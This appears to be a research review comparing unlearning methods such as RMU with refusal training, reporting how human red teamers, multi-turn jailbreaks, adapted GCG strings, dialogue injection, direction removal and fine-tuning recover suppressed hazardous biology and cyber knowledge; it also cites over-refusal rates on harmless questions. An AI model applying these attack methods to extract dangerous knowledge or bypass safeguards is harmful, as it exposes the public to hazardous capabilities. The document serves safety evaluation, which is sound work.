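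The free-text answers address a gap in the evidence from Łucki and colleagues, whose attacked RMU models often chose the right multiple-choice option and then wrote nonsense or confident errors. Here people judged whether the written answer was right, and a lucky guess is much less likely without four options. The red teamers could have supplied part of an answer while leading the model through a topic, but they had no technical training in biosecurity, so they are unlikely to have supplied most of it.

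In a voluntary survey afterwards, red teamers described the RMU model as unusually difficult, and one called it "definitely the most challenging" so far. Fictional framing, which usually works well, was not very effective. Obfuscation, indirect reasoning and a gradual approach over several turns worked better. The red teamers also found, just by reading the replies, the trigger words that Łucki and colleagues had traced through the activations.

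One of them could hardly discuss anything even loosely related to the forbidden subject, which suggests a loss of boundary knowledge.

### Why the lower rate on RMU doesn't favour unlearning

Human red-teamers succeeded against RMU 51.2% of the time, a lower rate than against any of the four HarmBench models. This is weak evidence that unlearning resisted people best, because the lead over circuit breakers is only half a point, and one more success on the biology questions would have reversed it. The standard error of a rate near one half on 43 questions is about 7.6 points.

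The larger gaps don't support the conclusion either, because the tasks differed. A model that doesn't refuse can complete many HarmBench requests, but it can still fail a biology question because it never learned the answer, whatever safeguard it has.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the original Llama 3 knew a share $k$ of the biology answers and guessed blindly among four options on the rest. Its multiple-choice accuracy would then satisfy

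$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.707,$$

which gives $k \approx 0.61$. If the 43 questions were typical, even an attack that removed the safeguard completely would succeed on only about 61% of them, and perhaps fewer, since writing an answer is harder than recognising one. The human rate of 51.2% may therefore be close to the most that anyone could have got. Li, Han and colleagues report no free-text score for the original model, or for the RMU model without an attack, so there is no way to work out the recovered share.

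Time and staffing differed too. The biology attackers had no time limit, which should have helped them, but only one person worked on each question, compared with up to three on a HarmBench request. Attackers picked their own questions, so some questions may have received little attention. The researchers suspect that attackers with training in biology would have done better.

The grading also differed, since GPT-4o could veto successes on HarmBench but not on the biology questions. Without that veto, the success rate against circuit breakers would have been about 58% rather than 51.7%, a change larger than the gap between circuit breakers and RMU. For these reasons, Li, Han and colleagues warn readers not to compare human success rates between the two experiments.

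Some of the differences make RMU look stronger than it was and others make it look weaker, so no simple correction will make the comparison fair. A fair comparison would need a refusal-trained model built from the same Llama 3 and tested on the same 43 questions by the same pool of people. The researchers published the RMU model's weights, so another team could build the refusal-trained model to compare with it. They also released 537 successful conversations, but removed many on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity for safety.

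The amount of work required may explain why nobody seems to have done this. The RMU experiment took about 5.6 hours of work per question. Researchers would need roughly 170 questions for each model, or more than 900 hours of attacks on each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 50% and 35%. Using the same questions for both models would reduce the number of questions needed somewhat.

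### Automated conversations against both safeguards

A short search of work from 2025 and 2026 turned up no human study that put refusal training and unlearning to the same questions. It did turn up one that used automated conversations. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, trained three chat models with SFT, DPO, unlearning and circuit breakers and ran the same multi-turn attacks on all of them. (*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) also reports a scripted multi-turn attack, but on five unlearning methods scored by multiple choice.)

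Their unlearning arm combined gradient ascent with training on refusals, as in Safe Unlearning, so it too mixes the two safeguards.

The table gives success rates for three attacks, in the order described here. ActorAttack sends a prepared series of related questions, RedQueen places the request in a scripted scenario, and Crescendo uses a second model to escalate gradually.

| Added training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
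|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5%, 25.0%, 34% | 76.0%, 39.5%, 62% | 70.0%, 49.5%, 40% |
| SFT | 19.5%, 0.5%, 8% | 21.0%, 6.0%, 18% | 37.5%, 22.0%, 18% |
| DPO | 17.5%, 5.0%, 14% | 38.0%, 12.0%, 24% | 44.5%, 19.0%, 28% |
| Unlearning with refusals | 38.5%, 1.5%, 12% | 38.0%, 21.0%, 12% | 24.0%, 9.0%, 10% |
| Circuit breakers | 16.5%, 0.5%, 10% | 15.5%, 5.5%, 12% | 15.0%, 11.5%, 12% |

Unlearning beat both kinds of refusal training on Mistral under all three attacks. On Llama 3 it did much worse than either kind against ActorAttack, and on Qwen it did worse than SFT against two of the three attacks. The Crescendo rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests that each model was tested on about 50 requests, so differences of a few points between those rates mean little.

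SFT did far better here than in the experiments of Zhang, Yang and colleagues, who trained it on only 100 plainly worded requests. Lu, Liu and colleagues used 1,680 multi-turn dialogues that ended in refusals. The harmful questions in those dialogues came from ActorAttack, which gave every method an advantage against that attack, but SFT also cut RedQueen's success rate on Llama 3 from 25% to 0.5%. Much of SFT's earlier weakness probably came from its training data.

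How well circuit breakers worked also depended on their training data. ActorAttack succeeded on 63% of requests to Qwen when its circuit breakers were trained without multi-turn examples, and on 15.5% after Lu, Liu and colleagues added such examples. The circuit breakers that people broke half the time in the Scale AI study were trained with the earlier, single-turn method, so multi-turn examples might have made the red teamers' job harder.

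Both methods also made the models refuse harmless questions, and which method did this more again depended on the model. Llama 3 refused 10.8% of the harmless XSTest questions after unlearning and 27.2% after SFT, so unlearning interfered less with ordinary use, though it gave weaker protection against ActorAttack. Qwen refused 58.4% after unlearning and 46.0% after SFT. Lu, Liu and colleagues caution that a low attack success rate means little when a model refuses so much. A different training strength might have changed the ranking on either measure.

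They also tried circuit breakers, SFT and DPO on two reasoning models, which write out a chain of steps before answering, but did not test unlearning on them. On the Llama-based model, ActorAttack succeeded 77.5% of the time against circuit breakers and 44.5% against SFT. On the ordinary chat models, it had succeeded less often against circuit breakers than against SFT.

The judges in these experiments looked for harmful content. Unlike the hand graders of the 43 biology questions, they did not check whether technical answers were correct.

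## Stress tests of unlearned models without a refusal-trained comparison

Several teams have attacked unlearned models without training a refusal model for comparison. These tests can show whether knowledge survived unlearning. If a prompt that contains no hint of the right answers recovers them, they must have come from the model. The tests don't establish whether refusal training would have resisted the same prompt better. They cover many more unlearning methods than the direct comparisons, and the methods differ so widely that it makes little sense to generalize about how well unlearning resists attack.

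### Few-shot prompts and rewording

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tried to recover unlearned knowledge by further training and with prompts that an ordinary chat user could write. They tested RMU and LLMU, the gradient-ascent method of Yao and colleagues, on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. In some prompts, they put five answered questions from another subject, such as law or physics, before the hazardous question. In others, they translated the question, turned it into a poem or removed its technical terms.

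They reported that accuracy rose by as much as 1,750%. That increase came from LLMU on Llama 3, where translation raised cybersecurity accuracy from 1.0% to 17.8%. Blind guessing would score 25%, so the model was still doing worse than a guesser. Scores this low are possible because the researchers marked a question wrong whenever the model wrote something other than an answer letter. If $r$ is the share of questions that the model answers with a letter and $a$ is its accuracy on those, then

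$$\text{accuracy} = r \times a.$$

For this model, $a$ was 51.4% before the attack and 46.8% after it, so $r$ must have risen from about 2% to about 38%. Translation made the model answer more often but didn't make its answers better. The original model scored 46.6%, so LLMU seems to have stopped the model from answering without removing much of its knowledge.

This outcome was likely because of how the researchers chose most of their models. They looked for versions that scored below 20% on the hazardous questions, but a model that still answers every question can't drop below 25% through forgetting alone.

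Prompting recovered less knowledge from models unlearned with RMU. On Zephyr, the best prompt raised accuracy on hazardous biology from 14.6% to 27.4%, but accuracy on the questions the model answered fell from 39.1% to 35.0%. On Llama 3, no prompt raised accuracy on answered questions to 35%, and Doshi and Stickland considered output below that level too close to chance to be useful. Prompting recovered more when they used RMU to remove biology as a whole, with Wikipedia articles as the forget set. Including five example questions with answers in the prompt then raised Llama 3's biology accuracy from 13.6% to 37.6%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered from 34.2% to 42.4%. The recovery was partial, since the original model scored 69.6%.

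Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, ran similar prompts against eight unlearning methods on models from the Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3 families. To separate knowledge from willingness to answer, they recorded both the answer letter each model wrote and the letter it rated most likely. The RMU model wrote a letter for only 40% of the biology questions and got about 40% of those right. With unanswered questions scored at chance, its overall accuracy was about 30%.

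Seven of the eight methods resisted the attacks. Three of them, RMU, circuit breakers and a projection method called PB&J, kept general ability close to the original model's, as measured by a short version of MMLU. The other four were GradDiff (gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set), RepNoise and two hardened variants of RMU called TAR and RMU+LAT. These four lost some general ability, which may explain part of their resistance.

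The eighth method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), trains a model to match a version of its own output in which words an expert would use are less likely. When Jang and colleagues put filler text in another language before each question, the ELM model's accuracy rose from about 30% to 57.3%. The original Zephyr scored 66.5%, so the filler restored about three quarters of the accuracy lost to unlearning. Because the filler contained no biology, this is strong evidence that ELM had left the knowledge in the model.

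Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, also found large differences between methods when they tested the small model Gemma-2-2B on cybersecurity questions. One of these methods uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which match a recognisable topic. The method suppresses a feature linked to cyber threats while the model runs. It doesn't change the weights, so it is not unlearning in the sense of further training. The researchers' own method, SSPU, does change the weights, and its training pushes the activations on hazardous text in directions based on the autoencoder's features.

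Wang and colleagues rewrote each question in four styles, including role-play and storytelling. Accuracy under autoencoder steering rose from 29.9% on the plain questions to 33–42% on the rewritten ones. SSPU stayed at or below 25%, and RMU was 2.8 points higher. The unmodified model scored only 37.6% on the plain questions, so some of the rewriting probably made the questions easier. The paper gives no score for the unmodified model on the rewritten questions, so the share of lost accuracy that the rewriting recovered is unknown.

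RMU resisted most reworded prompts in these three studies, although Scale AI's red teamers bypassed it in longer conversations. Attacks that need access to the weights gave less consistent results.

### Three attacks on five methods

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (August 2026) introduces WMDP++, which extends WMDP with attacks and a test of boundary knowledge. Its main measure of resistance is the highest accuracy that any of three attacks achieves. The attacks are the adapted GCG of Łucki and colleagues, a scripted version of Crescendo, and dialogue injection, which adds invented earlier turns in which the model agrees to comply. The researchers dropped PAIR because the attacking model kept including clues about the answer in its prompts.

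They compared RMU, ELM and NPO with two newer methods. SimNPO is a version of NPO without the frozen copy of the model, and OrthoGrad removes the part of each unlearning step that would interfere with the retain set. The table gives their biology results on Llama-3-8B, with recovered shares calculated from their accuracies.

| Method | No attack | Best of three attacks | Recovered share | MMLU | Boundary questions |
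|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.1% | – | – | 60.1% | 100% |
| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 7% | 40.2% | 26% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 44% | 53.9% | 48% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 62% | 49.0% | 36% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 79% | 37.1% | 29% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 84% | 53.8% | 38% |

Before any attack, the five methods score within about eight points of one another, and RMU and SimNPO are one point apart. Under attack, SimNPO scores 32 points higher than RMU. A developer choosing between them by the standard WMDP score would not see this difference.

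The paper credits RMU with "robust erasure", but this RMU model lost much more than hazardous knowledge. Its MMLU score fell by 20 points, and its accuracy on high-school and college biology fell from 74.7% to 37.9%. It scored little better than chance on the boundary questions. If a model can barely do biology, its failure to answer hazardous biology questions is poor evidence that unlearning can remove dangerous facts selectively.

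General damage doesn't fully explain the result, however. SimNPO lowered MMLU even further and did almost as badly on the boundary questions, but the adapted GCG still brought back most of its hazardous knowledge. SimNPO must have suppressed knowledge that remained in the model. RMU may have destroyed the knowledge or suppressed it in a way that this attack couldn't undo. One could investigate this by putting the attack string before the boundary questions and seeing whether those answers came back too, but the researchers don't report such a test.

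RMU can do less damage to Llama 3 than this. When Scale AI's researchers applied it to the chat version, MMLU fell by only 2.5 points. The WMDP++ team tuned RMU for Llama themselves, and their cybersecurity version was damaged more than their biology version. It scored 23.0% on MMLU, below chance, so it could no longer do multiple-choice questions on any subject. No attack raised its accuracy on hazardous questions above 26.6%, but the model had little ability left for an attack to exploit.

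### When a failed prompt hides surviving knowledge

On Llama 3, the two conversational attacks recovered almost no hazardous biology knowledge, whichever unlearning method was used, and neither raised accuracy above 26%. The one exception in cybersecurity was dialogue injection against OrthoGrad, which raised accuracy from 27.6% to 32.8%, recovering about 31% of the accuracy lost to unlearning. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* takes the general failure of these attacks as a sign that models are relatively safe from attackers without full access.

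SimNPO's biology scores suggest a less reassuring explanation, that extra text broke the model's ability to take the test. The model scored exactly 24.67% under dialogue injection, under Crescendo, and when answered questions came before the hazardous one, whether those were from the hazardous set, the boundary set or ordinary biology exams. A model that chose the same letter every time would produce this pattern, because its score would always be the share of questions with that correct answer. The adapted GCG showed that most of the knowledge was still there.

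Placing ordinary biology questions and their answers before the test question raised the hazardous accuracy of ELM on Zephyr from 26.6% to 55.8%. The best of the three attacks in the benchmark's main measure reached 54.1%. That measure omits both the answered-question prompts and the score without an attack. SimNPO on Zephyr scored 45.6% without an attack and 41.4% under the best of the three, so the measure understates its worst result. A worst-case measure should include every prompt the researchers tried, including the plain question.

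### Damage to boundary knowledge

WMDP++ tests boundary knowledge with 100 safe questions in biology and 100 in cybersecurity. GPT-5.2 sorted the hazardous WMDP questions into 25 topics per field, then wrote four questions on each topic, covering areas such as mechanisms, evolutionary history and diagnosis.

An unlearned model can lose little on MMLU and still do much worse on boundary questions. The public RMU version of Zephyr lost about one point on MMLU and about three on high-school and college biology, but its boundary score fell from 98% to 47%. In the cybersecurity tests, ELM on Llama 3 lost 6 points on MMLU and 59 on the boundary questions. No method in the biology tests kept half of the boundary questions right on Llama 3. SimNPO kept 67% right on Zephyr, but it also left much of the hazardous knowledge in place.

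Each field has only 100 questions, so a score near 40% has a standard error of about 5 points. The drop from 98% to 47% is therefore clear, but the order of methods with similar scores is not. There is also some doubt about what the questions measure. A human expert checked the cybersecurity set, but only language models checked the biology set. The researchers wanted PhD-level questions, but an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 69.1% on the hazardous questions got every biology question right, perhaps because the wrong options were too easy to spot.

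A low boundary score doesn't always mean the knowledge is gone, either. ELM on Zephyr scored 28% on the boundary questions alone and 93% when the prompt began with other boundary questions and their answers. The model had kept nearly all of this knowledge but couldn't use it in the ordinary format. Users would still experience that as damage, since few would think to start with solved examples. Other methods fell to about 25% with the same examples, so we can't tell from this result whether their boundary knowledge survived.

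### Two results for the same RMU model

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* reports a maximum accuracy under attack of 36.4% for RMU on Zephyr biology. Łucki and colleagues had reached 53.9% with the attack that the newer paper adopted. The papers' appendices rule out some explanations for the gap and make others more likely.

| Feature | Łucki and colleagues | *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* |
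|---|---|---|
| RMU model | Public Zephyr-7B version | The same version |
| Scoring | Likeliest of the four letters | The same |
| Accuracy before attack | 29.9%, or 31.7% with chat template | 31.7% |
| Accuracy under adapted GCG | 53.9%, or 51.4% with chat template | 36.4% |
| Preference for fluent strings | Removed | Kept |
| Starting the search | Repeatedly reused strings from easier prompts | Two stages |
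| Adjustments specific to RMU | Yes | None described |

Both teams attacked the same weights and scored answers the same way, so neither the model nor the scoring can explain the gap. The teams differed only in their prompts and search.

Prompt format may have contributed to the gap, since the strings of Łucki and colleagues were sensitive to it. Their sample prompt also names the subject in its opening line, unlike those in the newer paper. But the newer paper doesn't report whether its GCG test used the chat template, so there is no direct evidence that format caused the gap.

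Preferring fluent strings rules out some that might work, and Łucki and colleagues dropped this preference because they only wanted to know whether knowledge remained. The preference could have weakened the newer team's attack, but it can't easily explain the whole gap, because that attack worked against other methods, reaching 51.7% against NPO on Zephyr and 62.5% against OrthoGrad on Llama 3.

The adjustments for RMU fit the pattern of results better. Łucki and colleagues gave more weight to early tokens and had the search match the original model's activations on the question itself, because RMU's noise can begin before the question ends. The newer paper describes no such changes. If its researchers ran the general version of the attack, it should work on NPO and OrthoGrad but do poorly against RMU, as it did. But they used Łucki and colleagues' published code, which may have included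 some of these changes.

Chance could also have contributed. Dang and colleagues got only 30.9% with the adapted attack on their own RMU version of Zephyr. Nobody has repeated the attack on the public model while changing one setting at a time, so the cause remains uncertain.

The two results are compatible because both are lower bounds on what an attack can recover from the same model. The higher figure, 53.9%, therefore stands, and 36.4% is not RMU's worst case. The 28.1% for RMU on Llama 3 came from the same attack procedure as the 36.4%, so a search adapted to RMU might recover more there too.

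### A reversed ranking and the limits of answer letters

In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already used the adapted GCG on Llama 3 and obtained nearly the opposite ranking. They compared 12 methods on the chat version of the 8B model. RMU and other methods that disturb activations were generally vulnerable, while NPO, SimNPO and GradDiff were more resistant.

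The difference may lie in how each team trained its models. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, MMLU was 60% after RMU and 46% after NPO. In the WMDP++ biology tests on Llama 3, the order reversed, with 40% after RMU and 49% after NPO. In both cases, the model that had lost more general ability was harder to attack. SimNPO in WMDP++ was an exception, since it was both badly damaged and easy to attack. Still, Fan and colleagues suspect that models trained with NPO and related methods resist attacks partly because they can no longer generate text properly.

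They found that multiple-choice scores hide this kind of damage. On one biology question, the NPO and RMU models chose the same wrong letter, which would count as successful forgetting. When the researchers had the models write an answer instead, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string and the RMU model produced an incoherent phrase.

NPO and RMU also affected the scores of the answer letters differently. NPO pushed all four scores close to zero and to one another, while meaningless tokens scored far higher. A multiple-choice test then ranks four outputs that the model would hardly ever produce, and a slight change in the prompt might reorder them. RMU kept the letters as plausible outputs but changed their order. Two models can therefore have the same accuracy for different reasons.

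Fan and colleagues scored written answers by having a second model judge whether each reply implied the correct answer. RMU and NPO could have the same multiple-choice accuracy but very different scores on this test. The test wasn't fully open-ended, because the models still saw the four options and two examples of how to answer.

Multiple-choice tests can also overstate how useful a model remains. In the Gemma experiments of Wang and colleagues, NPO lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, only from 56.8% to 52.4%. But it lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require written solutions, from 43.8% to 0.8%. RMU lowered GSM8K accuracy only to 39.8%.

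The study by Fan and colleagues is a partial exception among these tests because two of its 12 methods, DPO and IDK+AP, are ones other researchers would call refusal training. IDK+AP trains the model to decline hazardous questions while still answering harmless ones normally. Fan and colleagues classify both methods, along with ELM, as rejection-based unlearning.

On multiple-choice questions, this group appeared to remove less of the hazardous knowledge than the other methods did. Results on written answers were more varied, and DPO did best within the group. DPO also stayed close to the original model at following instructions and solving mathematics problems, an advantage that had not shown up on MMLU.

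Under the adapted GCG, IDK+AP lost almost none of its protection, while ELM lost nearly all of its own. IDK+AP also held up better than RMU, although it harmed general ability more than DPO did. IDK+AP's multiple-choice accuracy changed little under attack, but if it started from a higher score, an attacker could still get more correct answers.

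## Evidence from activations and weights

The adapted prompt attack of Łucki and colleagues recovered part of the lost accuracy whether a model had RMU, NPO or DPO. To test whether the safeguards share this weakness because they hide knowledge in the same way, the researchers looked inside the same three versions of Zephyr-7B and altered them. Their results suggest that the safeguards hide knowledge in different parts of the network, but that each leaves much of it in the model.

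### Four tests on the same three models

Zephyr has 32 layers. Each one adds its output to a running total, stored as a list of numbers. After the last layer, the model converts this list into a score for every possible next token. The first test, known as the logit lens, applies that conversion after each layer. If the correct letter scores highest partway through, the model has computed the answer, even if later layers suppress it.

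The other three tests alter the model's activations or weights. The first removes a single direction from the activations at each layer, chosen to capture what the safeguard changed. The second deletes between 0.9% and 2.4% of the weights. The third briefly fine-tunes the model on ten examples from the retain set, which covers harmless biology. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's hazardous biology questions, where the unprotected model scored 64.4%.

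| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading intermediate layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Removing a direction | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Deleting a few weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

RMU hid the answers best from the first test and worst from the other three. Removing a direction recovered everything it had suppressed, compared with 62% for DPO and 45% for NPO. (The paper's text puts DPO's result in the first test at 56%, not 48.2%, but DPO comes last there either way.)

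The refusal-trained model falls between the two unlearned models in all three interventions, so the results don't show a general advantage for unlearning. NPO was the most resistant of the three. Some of its lead could come from general damage, but the lead remains after the MMLU correction used earlier for the prompt attack. With that correction, removing a direction recovers about 56% from NPO and 86% from DPO. The three methods also ranked the same with and without the chat template in the first three tests, but their order changed under the prompt attack.

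An intervention might add knowledge to a model instead of uncovering it. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found that some tests of unlearning add so much new information that they re-teach the model. This is a serious concern about fine-tuning on the forget set, but a much smaller one about the interventions here. Deleting weights can't teach a model any facts. Ten examples of harmless biology gave the RMU model about 400 more correct answers out of 1,273, and ten examples can't have contained all of those answers.

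The fine-tuning comparison isn't perfectly even, though. The RMU model was fine-tuned on ordinary text, while the NPO and DPO models were fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions, which could also have got them used to picking a letter again. Pal (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, reports that vulnerability to fine-tuning also differs substantially depending on whether the data come from the unlearned subject or another one. With 1,000 retain-set examples, however, all three of Łucki and colleagues' models recovered fully.

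### Why RMU's answers were hard to read

Like the probes of Li and colleagues, the logit lens detected almost no knowledge in the RMU model at any layer. But removing a direction restored accuracy to 64.7% without changing the weights, so the model must still have contained knowledge that the lens missed.

In the earlier notation, RMU's activations on hazardous text are $c\,u + \varepsilon$, the fixed random target plus a remainder. Removing the direction of $u$ after just one layer, the last that RMU had modified, raised accuracy to 56.7%. If training had reached its target exactly, $\varepsilon$ would be zero and this removal would have left no information for the later layers to use. The remainder evidently still carried much of what those layers needed to answer, and the random component had masked it.

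DPO left the answers easier to read from activations partway through the network, which suggests that later layers suppress them more. If the publisher's chatbot were trained with DPO, the murderer's name would become readable in the middle layers and then be suppressed before the output, whereas RMU would obscure it with noise from an early layer onwards.

Other unlearning methods may also act mainly in the later layers. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* studies models that have unlearned facts about fictional authors in five languages. It finds that the early layers are largely intact and that most of the change is in later ones. It also reports that steering the activations in a single direction reverses much of the suppression.

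### Whether RMU is unlearning or refusal

Arditi and Chughtai (2024) examined the public RMU model in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal note on the forum LessWrong. They found that activations on hazardous prompts grow sharply at the layer RMU targets, as if the model were adding a large vector of "junk". When they removed that vector's direction, the model wrote fluently again and regained about 71% of the lost accuracy in biology and 45% in cybersecurity.

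But it didn't answer quite like the original. In one example, it denied the existence of something the original model had named. Arditi and Chughtai concluded that RMU has a shallow part, the junk, and a deeper part that survives the junk's removal. They guessed that RMU had turned neurons that once helped with hazardous questions into sources of noise, but their attempts to check this were inconclusive.

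Much of the deeper part may have reflected the limits of the earlier note's intervention. Łucki and colleagues report that removing one direction throughout the network brought biology accuracy to 54.2%, in line with that note. Removing a separate direction at each layer recovered all of the lost accuracy in biology and about 93% of the lost accuracy in cybersecurity.

In the comments on the note, a WMDP co-author welcomed the findings and wondered whether RMU was still unlearning or a robust kind of refusal, and thought "circuit breaking" might be a better description. Another comment from the WMDP team pointed out that their paper had already acknowledged and tested RMU's weakness to attackers with access to the weights.

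One of the note's authors replied that refusal acts as an implicit classifier in front of the model. The model refuses prompts classified as harmful, and a jailbreak works by getting a harmful prompt misclassified. On this view, unlearning and circuit breaking interfere with the model's ability to produce harmful content, so they should still offer protection when the classifier fails.

RMU falls partly on each side of this distinction. Disguising hazardous keywords can stop its noise, so RMU also depends on something like a classifier. But its check seems to run throughout the prompt and the reply, while simple refusal training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. A check on every token is harder to evade, though an attacker can still try to fool it.

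### A direct test for refusal

If unlearning were just a form of refusal, switching off a model's refusals should bring back the unlearned knowledge. Work led by Arditi found that refusals in chat models depend on a single direction in the activations, so they can be switched off. A later informal experiment applied this method to six unlearned versions of the Llama-3-8B chat model.

The experiment found a clean refusal direction in only one of the six models, a variant of RMU. Removing it cut the model's refusals of harmful requests from 98% to zero, but biology accuracy didn't recover (the 95% confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points). Removing a different direction, derived from hazardous biology text, recovered 61% of the biology accuracy the model had lost. Refusing and suppressing biology were separate mechanisms, at least in this model.

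The test said little about the other five. Removing the best candidate direction only partly reduced refusals in the ordinary RMU model, and three models trained with gradient-ascent or NPO-style losses wrote too incoherently for their refusals to mean much. The sixth, trained with IDK+AP, had stopped refusing general harmful requests altogether, so it had no refusals to remove. (The original model refused 98% of them, so unlearning can weaken the refusal training a model already has.)

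So suppression can be distinct from refusal, but one clean result can't show how often it is. In this experiment, biology accuracy also recovered least under IDK+AP, the method closest to refusal training. Removing a direction derived from hazardous text restored 19% of the accuracy lost under IDK+AP, compared with 57% under ordinary RMU.

Fine-tuning on school mathematics, which is unrelated to biology, raised the ordinary RMU model's accuracy from 28.1% to 69.5%, compared with 73.2% for the original model. That recovery is hard to explain unless most of the knowledge had survived.

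### Tampering with 65 unlearned models

Che and colleagues tested many more models to see whether the success of tampering could predict the success of prompt attacks. They applied eight unlearning methods to the chat version of Llama-3-8B, using biology papers as the forget set. They saved eight versions of the model during each training run and added a public model, for a total of 65. They also took nine other versions of the same Llama model from earlier work, eight tuned to refuse and one uncensored.

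The tampering attacks disturbed activations, pruned weights or fine-tuned the model. The table covers the version of each method with the best unlearning score. The original model scored 70% on the hazardous biology questions. The recovered shares are calculated from the accuracies.

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Recovered by prompt | Recovered by tampering |
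|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 18% | 70% |
| RMU+LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 18% | 84% |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% | 5% | 91% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 30% | 102% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 3% | 85% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 2% | 88% |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% | 4% | 93% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 2% | 19% |

With every method, prompts recovered less than a third of the lost accuracy, while tampering recovered at least 70% with all but TAR. TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning, resisted tampering better but left the model barely able to write. The model scored 1.2 out of 10 on the conversation test MT-Bench, compared with 7.8 for the original model.

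The paper's main claim is that fine-tuning undoes unlearning within 16 training steps, though its appendix lists some runs of 25 and 50 steps. A single step on 64 harmless biology texts raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. GCG needed thousands of passes through the network to build its string and recovered far less accuracy.

The models tuned to refuse were also vulnerable to tampering, especially fine-tuning. However, Che and colleagues scored them on compliance with harmful requests, not on biology questions, so comparing the two halves of the study can't show which safeguard is harder to undo. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common toolkit for such tests and measures both harmfulness and general ability. Its harmfulness scores come from tests of refusal, so they wouldn't show how much technical knowledge a model had kept.

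### How well tampering predicts prompt attacks

On 64 of the 65 unlearned models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran another prompt attack that most of the team couldn't see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Evaluators could therefore use fine-tuning as a rough upper limit on what prompts can recover.

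Che and colleagues did not adapt their prompt attacks to each safeguard, which made the prompts easier for attacks on weights or activations to match. Their best prompt raised RMU's score to only 34%, whereas the adapted prompt attack of Łucki and colleagues raised it to 53.9% on Zephyr. Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples still beat the adapted attack on all three of Łucki and colleagues' biology models. Removing a direction was a less reliable upper bound on prompt attacks, since the adapted prompt did slightly better against NPO.

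A ceiling is little help in predicting which method will resist prompts best. In the table, RMU ranked second worst against prompts but second best against tampering. The success of milder tampering, such as pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text, tracked the success of prompts more closely. Adding tampering results to prompt results improved predictions of the worst prompt attack from 0.77 to 0.83 on a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, but it didn't improve predictions of the average attack. The 65 models also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because most are snapshots from the same eight training runs.

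Fine-tuning beat the single-turn prompt attacks on every refusal-tuned model except the uncensored one, which had no safeguard to undo. Across only nine models, there was no clear correlation between the success of tampering and the success of those attacks. Tampering success did correlate with that of Cascade, a private multi-turn attack, but generally didn't exceed it. Tampering success therefore can't be relied on as an upper limit for prompt attacks when an attacker can hold a conversation.

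Casper (2025), a co-author of the study, argues in the talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* that developers should prioritize resistance to tampering even for models whose weights they keep private. If a model withstands direct changes to its weights, developers have less reason to fear a prompt nobody has thought of. The results support using tampering tests as a warning, but not as a substitute for testing prompts.

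### From surviving knowledge to a working prompt

Someone with a model's weights can set its activations to any value, but a prompt can only produce activations that some sequence of tokens leads to. There may be no prompt that has the same effect as removing a direction from the activations or taking a training step. So a prompt might be able to retrieve knowledge left in the weights, but this isn't certain.

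If a prompt can recover the unlearned knowledge, a user still has to find it. RMU resisted the straightforward prompts that Jang and colleagues tried, even though direct access to the model's activations can restore all the lost accuracy. Che and colleagues tried translation and prompts with many examples, but left both attacks out of their study because the attacks consistently failed. Łucki and colleagues used a string that worked against RMU, but they needed the model's weights to build it.

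Recovered accuracy can also overstate what a user would get. The informal experiment on six unlearned models included a sample of written replies to questions whose answers changed after a direction was removed. Among the replies counted as recoveries, the reasoning supported the correct answer in only 40% to 47%.

For circuit breakers, the best prompt in Che and colleagues' tests reached 28% and the best tampering attack reached 66%. The most a determined user could achieve with prompts alone probably lies between those figures, but testing the weights can't show where.

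## Choosing between removal and refusal in practice

Neither unlearning nor refusal training is reliably better at resisting prompt attacks, so developers must choose between them on other grounds. Much depends on what users can do to the model besides send it text, and on whether the harm comes from a set of facts or from how someone uses the answer. Developers can also keep unwanted knowledge out of the training text.

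### A chat window only

If users can only send prompts, the relevant evidence comes from standard jailbreaks, human red teamers and automated conversations. It favours some ways of training over others, but doesn't favour either unlearning or refusal training overall. SFT did badly when trained on 100 plainly worded requests, but often matched or beat unlearning when trained on multi-turn dialogues. A developer who already has a refusal-trained model may therefore gain more from training it on varied attack examples than from switching to unlearning.

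A company that hosts its own model can also add classifiers, separate models that screen requests, replies or activations. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, warn that even these are vulnerable to jailbreaks that are easy to find. Unlearning could still be worth adding, because a request that gets past the classifiers and the refusals would reach a model less able to answer it.

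### An interface that allows fine-tuning

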